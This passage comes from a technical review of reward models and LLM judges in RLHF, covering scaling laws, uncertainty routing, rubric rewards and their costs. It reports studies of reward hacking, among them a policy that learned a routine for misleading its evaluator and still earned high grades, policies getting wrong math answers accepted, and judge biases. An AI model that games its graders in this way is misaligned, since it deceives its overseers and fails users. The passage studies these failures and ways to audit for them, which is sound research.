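A KL penalty made the policy stop sooner, much like ending the run early, but did not change the relationship between distance and true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The same curve also fits methods with no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarization models with DPO and two similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the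 true reward. With a loose limit on drift, most runs performed best after a quarter of the data. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so the policies had also exploited other weaknesses.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one. With $M$ comparisons behind the reward model and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

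$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

The first term limits how much can be learned from the comparisons about which responses are good, and the second limits how far the policy can move toward those responses. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving the policy further brings no reliable gain and risks over-optimization. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling that number justifies only about 0.7 nats more.

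For Xu and colleagues' setup, adding all 21,363 verdicts to the 6,766 human comparisons would raise $\log M$ from 8.8 to 10.2 and the limit on the gain by about 8%. Verdicts that the program uses once and discards do not add to $M$. The theory assumes that the team chooses its comparisons without knowing anything about the rewards, and a router violates that assumption. The rule fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, but those experiments involved selecting or reweighting finished responses instead of training a policy. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain, so the rule indicates how a budget should grow but not how large it should be.

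### Policies trained against stronger judges

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reasoning judges resist exploitation. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models of different sizes to reproduce the grades, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Each trained judge then supplied all the rewards for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Finally, the gold judge graded the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

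Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the top grade of 9 from their own judge while their gold grades dropped. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the drop and led to a higher peak gold grade. None of the four KL penalty strengths tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge prevented the drop.

The reasoning judges were first distilled to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning. Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions kept improving, as scored by the gold judge. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) and what happened to the policies trained with it.

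| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policies' gold grades |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, medium reasoning effort | 86.0 | Lower than with high effort |
| 8B, low reasoning effort | 79.9 | More severe hacking |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Collapsed |
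| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Collapsed |

Agreement on a fixed test did not predict these outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement led to a collapse. The 4-billion-parameter judge that did well differed in agreement by less than one point from its undistilled version, which did badly. Distillation also did not help at every size. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still got worse, though less severely than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart.

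The results so far favor reasoning judges. But when the researchers read responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that the policy had stopped doing what users asked. It had learned a routine for misleading the evaluator about the quality of its responses, and used it in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge gave these responses high grades, even though its instructions warned against responses written to win a high score. Several further changes to the instructions did not help.

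The routine also worked on Arena-Hard, which uses a different judge and different prompts, and compares responses instead of grading them. On creative writing, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2%. A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge learned a similar behavior and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's difficult technical prompts. The Qwen policies scored lower.

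So distillation probably made the small judges better at grading, but it may also have given them the gold judge's weaknesses, so that both overrated the same responses. The rising gold grades can't separate these effects, since the gold judge was itself wrong about the best-scoring policy.

### Tests with known answers

Math avoids this problem because a program can check the answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school math against judges that saw no reference solution and answered yes or no without reasoning. The table shows the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's results on new problems over 150 steps.

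| Judge | Answers accepted (%) | Answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59 → 94 | 33 → 21 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60 → 88 | 33 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |

The best judge limited the damage but did not make the policy better at math. The judge may not be the reason, since rewarding this policy for correct answers didn't produce a clear gain either. But for a larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while accuracy under the best judge stayed flat. Within a model family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers by the end. Across families, size was a poor predictor, and the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters performed differently despite their similar size.

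Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same pattern with much stronger models at Google DeepMind. Their policy was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The reward rose throughout training, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. An even weaker judge led to faster hacking. The reward was the average of eight verdicts per response, so asking the same judge repeatedly did not prevent the hacking.

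Adding a critic helped. The same policy also learned to write short critiques of its solutions, which the judge read before deciding. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3% for training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points, because without known answers a team can't tell when a run has passed its peak.

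### Confident errors under partial judging

In all these experiments, the judge scored every response. Uncertainty-based routing keeps the preference model's label for most pairs, including those where that model is confident but wrong. Training then pushes the policy toward those errors because they still earn a high reward.

A small example shows how. Good answers have a true quality of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. Answers with flaw A or flaw B are worth 0, but the reward model gives both a 2. It is confident about A and uncertain about B. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives each response a probability proportional to

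$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/0.2}.$$

| | Good answers (%) | Flaw A (%) | Flaw B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 98.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward model only | 24.8 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Accurate judge scores every uncertain case | 39.8 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| Accurate judge scores a random 18% | 66.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Routing eliminates flaw B, and flaw A takes over much of its share. Random judging lowers the average score of both flaws from 2 to 1.64. That is still too high, but it makes the flaws much less attractive. The order of the last two rows depends on where the errors are. Without flaw A, routing would remove the problem completely, while random judging would not.

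Routing generally did better than random judging in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but these runs are a weak test of hacking because they lasted only 76 batches. The policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments needed 700 to 1,000 steps before their gold grades began to climb quickly. A longer run gives the policy more time to find flaw A.

### Does uncertainty rise as the policy drifts?

The router might adapt as the policy drifts, because more pairs should exceed the uncertainty threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes unfamiliar responses as an inevitable result of training and says that the reward model evaluates them with high uncertainty. Xu and colleagues' uncertainty score was higher on unfamiliar benchmarks than on data like the training set, but they don't report how it changed during a run.

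The best evidence for the reply comes from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained a reward model to compress each response into a small representation that keeps what predicts human preference and discards the rest. They then measured how far new responses lay from those of the policy before RLHF:

$$D_M(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

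Here $s$ is a response's representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the earlier policy's representations. The distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the earlier policy's responses varied little. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking were clear outliers, while normal responses stayed close to the earlier policy's responses. Penalizing this distance during training reduced hacking.

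This supports measuring distance, but not necessarily in an ordinary reward model. Miao and colleagues report that the outliers appeared only in their compressed representation, not in standard reward models. Xu and colleagues' SNGP model limits how much one layer can stretch distances but has no such compression, so it is unclear whether the outliers would appear in it. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a method that subtracts uncertainty from the reward works as long as the uncertainty estimate is small for typical responses and large for atypical ones.

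Some exploited responses may be typical, such as long answers, which a model can learn to prefer from its own training data. The wrong solutions that Wang's judges accepted were fluent and, in one case where lengths were compared, about as long as the others. One had a single mistake, in the final sum, so a distance measure would be unlikely to flag it.

A team could test this reply by repeating the random checks of unrouted pairs, suggested earlier, throughout a long run. If the preference model's error rate on these pairs stays flat while the share of uncertain pairs grows, the reply is right. If the error rate rises, the policy is moving toward responses that the preference model confidently misjudges. With 200 pairs per check, a rise from 10% to 20% would be almost three standard errors.

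A stricter version would introduce the error deliberately. A team could change some preference labels so that longer answers win, train the preference model on them, and check whether the router sends the affected pairs to the judge as the policy's answers get longer.

### The judge's own biases

Even perfect routing would not correct the judge's errors. Position bias, as explained earlier, mostly adds noise. A bias toward length is more dangerous because the policy controls how much it writes. In early versions of Kenton and colleagues' debate training, which had no word limit, the critiques grew much longer and soon persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also prevented the critic from making more detailed points.

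Judges also tend to favor their own answers. In the medical evaluation *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, even after a correction for position. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it comes from the text itself. In the child-safety benchmark *CAREBench* (2026), the judges Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were also modestly more lenient toward responses from their own model families, after accounting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's responses were.

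Some apparent self-preference is ordinary error. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept its own wrong answer because it can't detect the mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model. If the rates are 40% and 35%, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

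In group-based training, a judge that gives every model in the policy's family the same bonus does no harm, because the bonus cancels when advantages are computed. A bonus that varies between rollouts is a problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text. If that applies to rollouts, those that sound more like the judge would score higher, and the policy would drift toward the judge's style. Even a uniform bonus matters in evaluation, where the policy's answers are compared with those of other models.

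### When language models grade the result

Agreement with people, the usual reason to trust a judge, is measured as an average over ordinary responses. It exceeded 80% in Zheng and colleagues' tests of GPT-4. If 1% of the graded responses have a flaw that the judge always misses, the flaw lowers agreement by at most one percentage point. After training, the same flaw could appear in most of the policy's responses.

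There is much less evidence about how well judges agree with people on optimized responses. Gao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and the 2026 scaling-law paper all used a model, rather than people, to make the final judgments. The exception is at Alibaba, where engineers adopted no more replies from the policy trained with the judge than from the one trained with the cheap scorer.

This affects how to read the small gains in Xu and colleagues' experiments. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the verdicts during training, and GPT models graded the finished policies. If both rate a confident tone more highly, for example, the policy can raise its benchmark score by adopting that tone without helping users more. A shared bias that added one or two points could account for the whole gain over training without a judge. The comparison between routing and random judging is more reliable because R1 supplied verdicts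 in both runs.

A different grader model helps only if it has different weaknesses. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gold judge and the benchmark judge, GPT-4.1, both came from OpenAI, so the scores don't show whether a judge from another company would have been fooled too. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge, because GPT-4.1's results are easier to reproduce.

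### Random audits

Before training, a team can predict which flaw a policy will exploit by checking how often the policy produces each flaw and the judge accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) showed that the first flaw a policy exploits is usually one that it already produces and the judge already accepts. The team still needs audits during training to catch flaws that nobody thought to check for.

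The audited responses should be a random sample. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, which would provide useful training data but would miss the same confident errors that the router misses. If a flaw appears in a share $f$ of the responses, the chance of seeing it at least once among $n$ random ones is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

To have a 95% chance of finding a flaw, a reader needs to see 59 responses if the flaw affects 5% of them, or 299 if it affects 1%. Someone could read 59 responses in an afternoon. The deceptive routine in Liu and colleagues' experiment would have been obvious from the first few, although the gold judge's grades did not reveal it.

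Besides reading responses to find flaws, people can compare them blind to measure whether the policy is still improving. They see one response from the current policy and one from the starting policy, in random order, and choose the better one. With 400 comparisons, the win rate is accurate to about 5 percentage points either way. Repeating this at several checkpoints shows roughly where quality peaks, which the training reward can't show. But 400 comparisons are too few to confirm a small gain. Distinguishing a win rate of 51.7% from an even split would take about 3,500.

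A judge from an unrelated model family is much cheaper than human reviewers and can cover more responses, so it makes sense to use the judge often and people occasionally. The team should check the judge's verdicts against human verdicts on the same responses, especially late in the run. It should also keep the auditing judge's verdicts out of training, because a policy rewarded on them can learn to exploit that judge as well.

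## When is the money better spent on a better reward model?

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model from 2025, scores 82.6% on RM-Bench without a judge. The routed system of Xu and colleagues scores 81.9% after sending 44% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1. At the Fable price estimated earlier, those 5,270 calls would cost about \$270, and every new set of responses would need new calls.

The comparison is uneven because Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained their models on 26 million curated preference pairs, while Xu and colleagues had 6,766, and the base models also differ. But one Skywork model is built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base that Xu and colleagues used, and it scores 92.8%. That is 25 points above Xu and colleagues' preference model without a judge and almost 5 points above R1 judging every pair. On the hard comparisons it scores 86.5%, against 78.9%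 for R1. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the training data, and on this benchmark better data raised the score more than a judge could.

The better reward model also produced better policies. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 31.6 on four benchmarks when trained with Skywork's 2024 reward model of the same size, and 40.9 when trained with the new one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 45.9 to 52.3. On the first version of Arena-Hard, the new reward model added 11 points for Llama and 8 for Qwen, whereas R1's verdicts added 1.7 points in Xu and colleagues' largest run. These gains aren't directly comparable, because the Skywork policies started from pretrained models, while Xu and colleagues started from a finished chat model with less room to improve. Still, a team with a weak reward model should try replacing it before paying for a judge. The Skywork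 weights are public, so trying them takes little more than setup time.

A good reward model changes where a judge is useful. R1 is less accurate than this one on RM-Bench, so calling it on random pairs there would now make the labels worse. JudgeBench, a test of difficult questions with objectively correct answers, shows a more mixed picture:

| JudgeBench accuracy (%) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini, high effort |
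|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 76.6 | 59.1 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning | 75.5 | 82.7 | 89.8 |
| Math | 89.3 | 80.4 | 87.5 |
| Coding | 78.6 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Average | 80.0 | 78.8 | 86.2 |

R1 would correct about 14 labels per 100 calls on coding pairs but introduce about 17 errors per 100 calls on knowledge pairs. A team that adopts a reward model like this one could still call a judge for code and reasoning, but not for factual questions.

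### What better training data costs

Collecting more pairs is not enough without checking them. In an early version of the Skywork project, adding 12 million unchecked public pairs to the starting data barely improved the reward model. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

For the checking, annotators labeled some pairs with the help of search engines and chatbots. The program then looked for unlabeled pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. A group of strong language models labeled these, with related human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. In a later stage, reward models trained on these labels filtered the remaining public data.

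In a test of one round, filtering data with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Without human guidance, language models agreed with the verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With guidance and similar examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. A judge's verdicts may therefore be a poor substitute for human labels unless people have labeled some pairs first. Most of the language models that did the labeling were from 2024 and 2025, and a current frontier model would probably need less help.

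Liu and colleagues estimate that each human label cost between \$0.10 and \$0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels at a total cost of \$8,000 to \$80,000. The paper's planning prices are 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for a guided language model label and 1 cent for automatic filtering. At those prices, \$50,000 would buy a dataset that combines 50,000 human labels, 300,000 guided labels and a million filtered pairs. The same sum would pay for the Fable calls in about 45 runs at Xu and colleagues' heaviest setting. A dataset on this scale makes no sense for a group that plans three runs, but a laboratory that trains policies every week could recover the cost within a year.

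### One model that reasons only when unsure

A team can also build the quick scorer and the judge into a single model. F/S-RM, the fast-slow reward model of Wu and colleagues, reads two responses and assigns probabilities to the answers A and B as its first token. It either returns the likelier answer or continues with written reasoning. Two measures of confidence decide which:

$$C^I=\left|\pi(A)-\pi(B)\right|,\qquad C^T=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{top }k}\log\pi(t).$$

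$C^I$ is the gap between the two answers. $C^T$ covers the $k=20$ likeliest tokens other than A and B, and it falls when the model gives those irrelevant tokens more probability. The model reasons only if

$$C^I<\tau_I\quad\text{and}\quad C^T<\tau_T.$$

The thresholds are the average values of the two measures on training pairs that the model ranked correctly. If the model gives A 55%, B 40% and spreads the other 5% evenly over 20 tokens, $C^I$ is 0.15 and $C^T$ is 6.0. If those tokens shared only 0.02%, $C^T$ would be 11.5. With $\tau_T=8$, the model would reason in the first case and answer immediately in the second, even if the odds between A and B were equally close.

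The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter version. Token savings are relative to reasoning about every pair.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once (%) | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Reasons when unsure (%) | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 |
| Always reasons (%) | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Tokens saved (%) | 39.1 | 22.3 | 6.2 |

On average the hybrid used 22.5% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Of the 1,523 quick answers that reasoning would have corrected, the rule sent 1,459 on for reasoning. The other 64 were confident mistakes, which other uncertainty-based routers also miss.

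The savings are modest because the model still reasoned about 61% of the comparisons. Xu and colleagues called their judge for at most 18% of pairs during training, so a team with a similar budget would need much stricter thresholds and lose some accuracy. Reasoning is also slow for a model of this size. The hybrid averaged 16 seconds per RM-Bench comparison on one A100 that handled one comparison at a time. At \$2 per GPU-hour, each comparison costs 0.9 cents, more than the estimated 0.6 cents for a call to the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. Batching comparisons would cut the cost considerably, so a team should measure it under realistic load.

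F/S-RM needs no outside judge, and Wu and colleagues trained it on only 20,000 pairs, so it is a realistic option for teams that can't assemble millions. But the tests used fixed comparisons, which only loosely predict training results.

### Paying the strong model once

A live judge charges for every verdict in every run. A team can instead pay a strong model to label a dataset once and train a small judge on the labels. If the labels and training cost $F$, a call to the strong judge costs $c_J$ and a call to the small one costs $c_S$, the small judge becomes cheaper after

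$$n=\frac{F}{c_J-c_S}$$

calls. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, had a large Qwen model evaluate about 109,000 pairs for this purpose. With Fable, that many comparisons would cost about \$5,700, or half as much at the batch price. Even the full price is less than the \$6,070 for judging every pair in one run of Xu and colleagues' size.

The labels should cover more than which response wins. Chen and colleagues' judge writes a list of criteria, compares the responses on each one and then chooses a winner. When they rewarded it only for choosing the right winner, its verdict accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. It had learned to pick a winner and then fill in reasons to match. Part of their fix was to train a second model to judge one criterion at a time without seeing the final verdict,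 and to reward the judge for agreeing with that model. Accuracy then rose to 76.7% for verdicts and 65.8% for criteria. This matters because judges that chose the right winner for the wrong reasons did badly as a source of reward in Lai and colleagues' experiments.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduces the influence of any single teacher by training the small judge on the median grade from several frontier-model teachers, which grade each response on every criterion. If two teachers give full credit and one gives none, the median is still full credit. The median can't remove an error that most of the teachers share, and a policy can still learn to exploit a distilled judge.

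### One rubric per prompt

A strong model can also describe what a good response to each prompt would contain, leaving a cheaper model to check the responses. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write a weighted list of criteria for every training prompt before training began. During training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much smaller model, marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, which counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. The rubric score $s_r$ is the weighted average of these marks. The same model also grades the whole response from 0 to 10, which gives $s_g$ after division by 10. Where the prompt sets explicit limits, such as a word count or a forbidden phrase, short programs check them, and $s_c$ is the share of checks passed. The reward is

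$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps, because overall grades become less informative as the responses to a prompt get closer in quality. If a prompt has no checkable limits, the formula leaves out $s_c$ and divides by $1+\alpha$.

Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a response meets the first, partly meets the second and misses the third. Its rubric score is $(5+1.5+0)/10=0.65$. If its overall grade is 7 and it passes one of two checks, the reward at the start of training is $(0.65+0.5+0.7)/3=0.62$.

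Each training step used 32 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so 800 steps produced about 410,000 rollouts from 13,000 prompts. With one GPT-5 call per prompt, each call covered about 32 rollouts. Assuming 1,000 input and 2,000 output tokens per rubric, Fable could write all the rubrics for about \$1,100. Having Fable grade every rollout separately would cost almost \$20,000. Rubrics would save much less in a run like Xu and colleagues', with four rollouts per prompt and one pass over the data. The rubrics would cost about \$1,700, more than the judge calls in any of their runs, unless the team reused the rubrics.

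Applying the rubrics also takes compute. Weng and colleagues ran the scoring model on 16 H800 GPUs, as many as they used for training. Even with scoring and generation running in parallel, a training step took 43.5% longer than with a simple rule-based reward. A faster but less accurate scorer reduced the delay to 7.7%.

Rubrics also don't replace an overall judgment. On RewardBench 2, the scoring model reached 77.0% with rubrics alone, 80.0% with overall grades alone and 84.7% with both. Adding the programs brought it to 85.1%. When an open-weight Qwen model wrote the rubrics instead of GPT-5, the full system still scored 84.5%. But writing 1,865 rubrics took that model six hours on 16 H800s, or about 10 cents per rubric at \$2 per GPU-hour, so open weights give a team more control but don't clearly save money.

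Weng and colleagues also compared their reward with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 7-billion-parameter policy and prompts. IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows explicit instructions, and WritingBench uses GPT-4.1 to grade the model's writing.

| Reward during training | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
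| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubrics only | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubrics, overall grade and programs | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

Most of the advantage is in following instructions, where a rubric can list the prompt's requirements and a program can check some of them. On writing, the reward model did nearly as well as the full system and slightly better than rubrics alone. Rubrics are therefore worth considering first when prompts contain many explicit requirements, but a good reward model may be enough for general writing.

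Small models can apply rubrics too. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a probe, a small classifier that reads judgments from the model's internal activations, so the model doesn't have to write them out. On science questions, training with this judge raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts led to a score of 0.594 and needed 10.7 times as much judging time. *Rubricon* (2026) used a similar division of labor for medical questions, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite applying generated rubrics to every rollout. The same model also graded the finished policy, so responses that exploit its grading errors could inflate the final score, even though physicians wrote the criteria for that evaluation.

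### What developers use and how scorers rank

Little public information is available about what large developers do. Weng and colleagues cite the technical reports on Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as signs that rubrics, generative reward models and programmatic checks matter in large-scale training. This suggests that developers mix several kinds of reward, but it doesn't show how they divide the budget or whether they route individual comparisons by uncertainty.

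The best reward models and the best judge-based systems score similarly on benchmarks. RewardBench 2 is harder than its predecessor and mostly tests whether a scorer can find the best of several responses.

| Scorer | Type | RM-Bench (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | Reward model | 96.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 92.8 | 84.1 |
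| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with rubrics and programs | Judge | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Judge | 88.1 | – |
| F/S-RM, 8B hybrid | Both | 87.9 | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, overall grade only | Judge | 87.5 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 82.6 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | – | 79.5 |
| Chen and colleagues' 8B judge | Judge | 75.7 | – |

The 40M model in the top row is an experimental release also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. Chen and colleagues published their results in November 2026, but they compared their judge mainly with older models and left out Skywork-Reward-V2 and F/S-RM. None of these comparisons includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which would probably score higher than the judges in the table. A team that can afford one of them has to run its own comparison with the reward models.

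### A pilot before the run

A pilot on the policy's rollouts can do this for less than \$700. Suppose a team plans a run with 116,736 pairs, as many as Xu and colleagues used. It samples rollout pairs from the current policy and sorts them by the reward model's uncertainty into three bands: the most uncertain 5%, the next 15% and the other 80%. Two people label the pairs in each band, without seeing the reward model's or Fable's judgments, until the band has 150 pairs with a clear winner. At 70 cents a label, the 900 labels cost \$630. Running Fable on the 450 pairs adds \$23.

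The results might look like this:

| Uncertainty band | Pairs in the run | Reward model correct (%) | Judge correct (%) | Net errors corrected per 100 calls | Cost per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 5,837 | 60 | 84 | 24 | \$0.22 |
| Next 15% | 17,510 | 72 | 84 | 12 | \$0.43 |
| Other 80% | 93,389 | 87 | 89 | 2 | \$2.60 |

The last column is the price of a call, 5.2 cents, divided by the judge's lead. To see how reliable a lead is, the team counts the share of pairs $b$ that only the judge gets right and the share $c$ that only the reward model gets right. The lead is $b-c$, and its standard error is

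$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If $b=0.30$ and $c=0.06$ in the top band, the judge's lead is 24 points with a standard error of 4.5, which is clear enough to act on. In the lowest band, $b=0.08$ and $c=0.06$ give a lead of 2 points with a standard error of 3, so the judge might not be better there. The team should stop after the top two bands. Judging those 23,347 pairs would cost about \$1,210 and correct about 3,500 labels, or about 35 cents per corrected label.

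The team can use the same 450 pairs to test the alternatives. The cheapest is another reward model that the team can download. If its accuracy across all the pairs in a run is 3 percentage points higher than the current model's, it corrects as many labels as the judge would and adds almost nothing to the cost of each run. The sample contains far too many uncertain pairs, so the team must weight each band by its share of the run when computing overall accuracy. With only 150 pairs from the largest band, the estimate is accurate to within about 5 points, so if the result is close, the team needs to label more pairs from that band.

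Xu and colleagues suggest replacing R1 with a smaller generative reward model. If such a judge were right on 80% of the pairs in the top two bands, it would correct about 2,570 labels. Even at the 0.9 cents per comparison measured for F/S-RM without batching, the calls would cost \$210, or 8 cents per corrected label. If the team had to train the judge first, using the 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours estimated earlier, the savings over Fable would cover the training cost after two or three runs.

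To estimate the benefit of more training pairs, the team can train its reward model on half of its current data and measure how much accuracy the other half adds. This needs a larger held-out set than the pilot provides. Suppose doubling the data from 3,383 to 6,766 pairs raised accuracy by 2 points and doubling it again would do the same. At 50 cents each, another 6,766 pairs would cost \$3,383 and correct about 2,330 labels per run. That is \$1.45 per corrected label after one run and 29 cents after five, so the data would become cheaper per corrected label than Fable in the fifth run. If later policies write very different text, the gain will shrink and the team will need new labels sooner.

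A better reward model leaves fewer errors for a judge to fix, so the team should repeat the judge comparison after changing the reward model, using the same human labels and recomputed uncertainty bands. If the judge still leads by 20 points in the top band, it is worth calling there. If its lead has dropped to 3 points, each corrected label costs \$1.73, and the money would be better spent on human labels for the pairs that both scorers get wrong.
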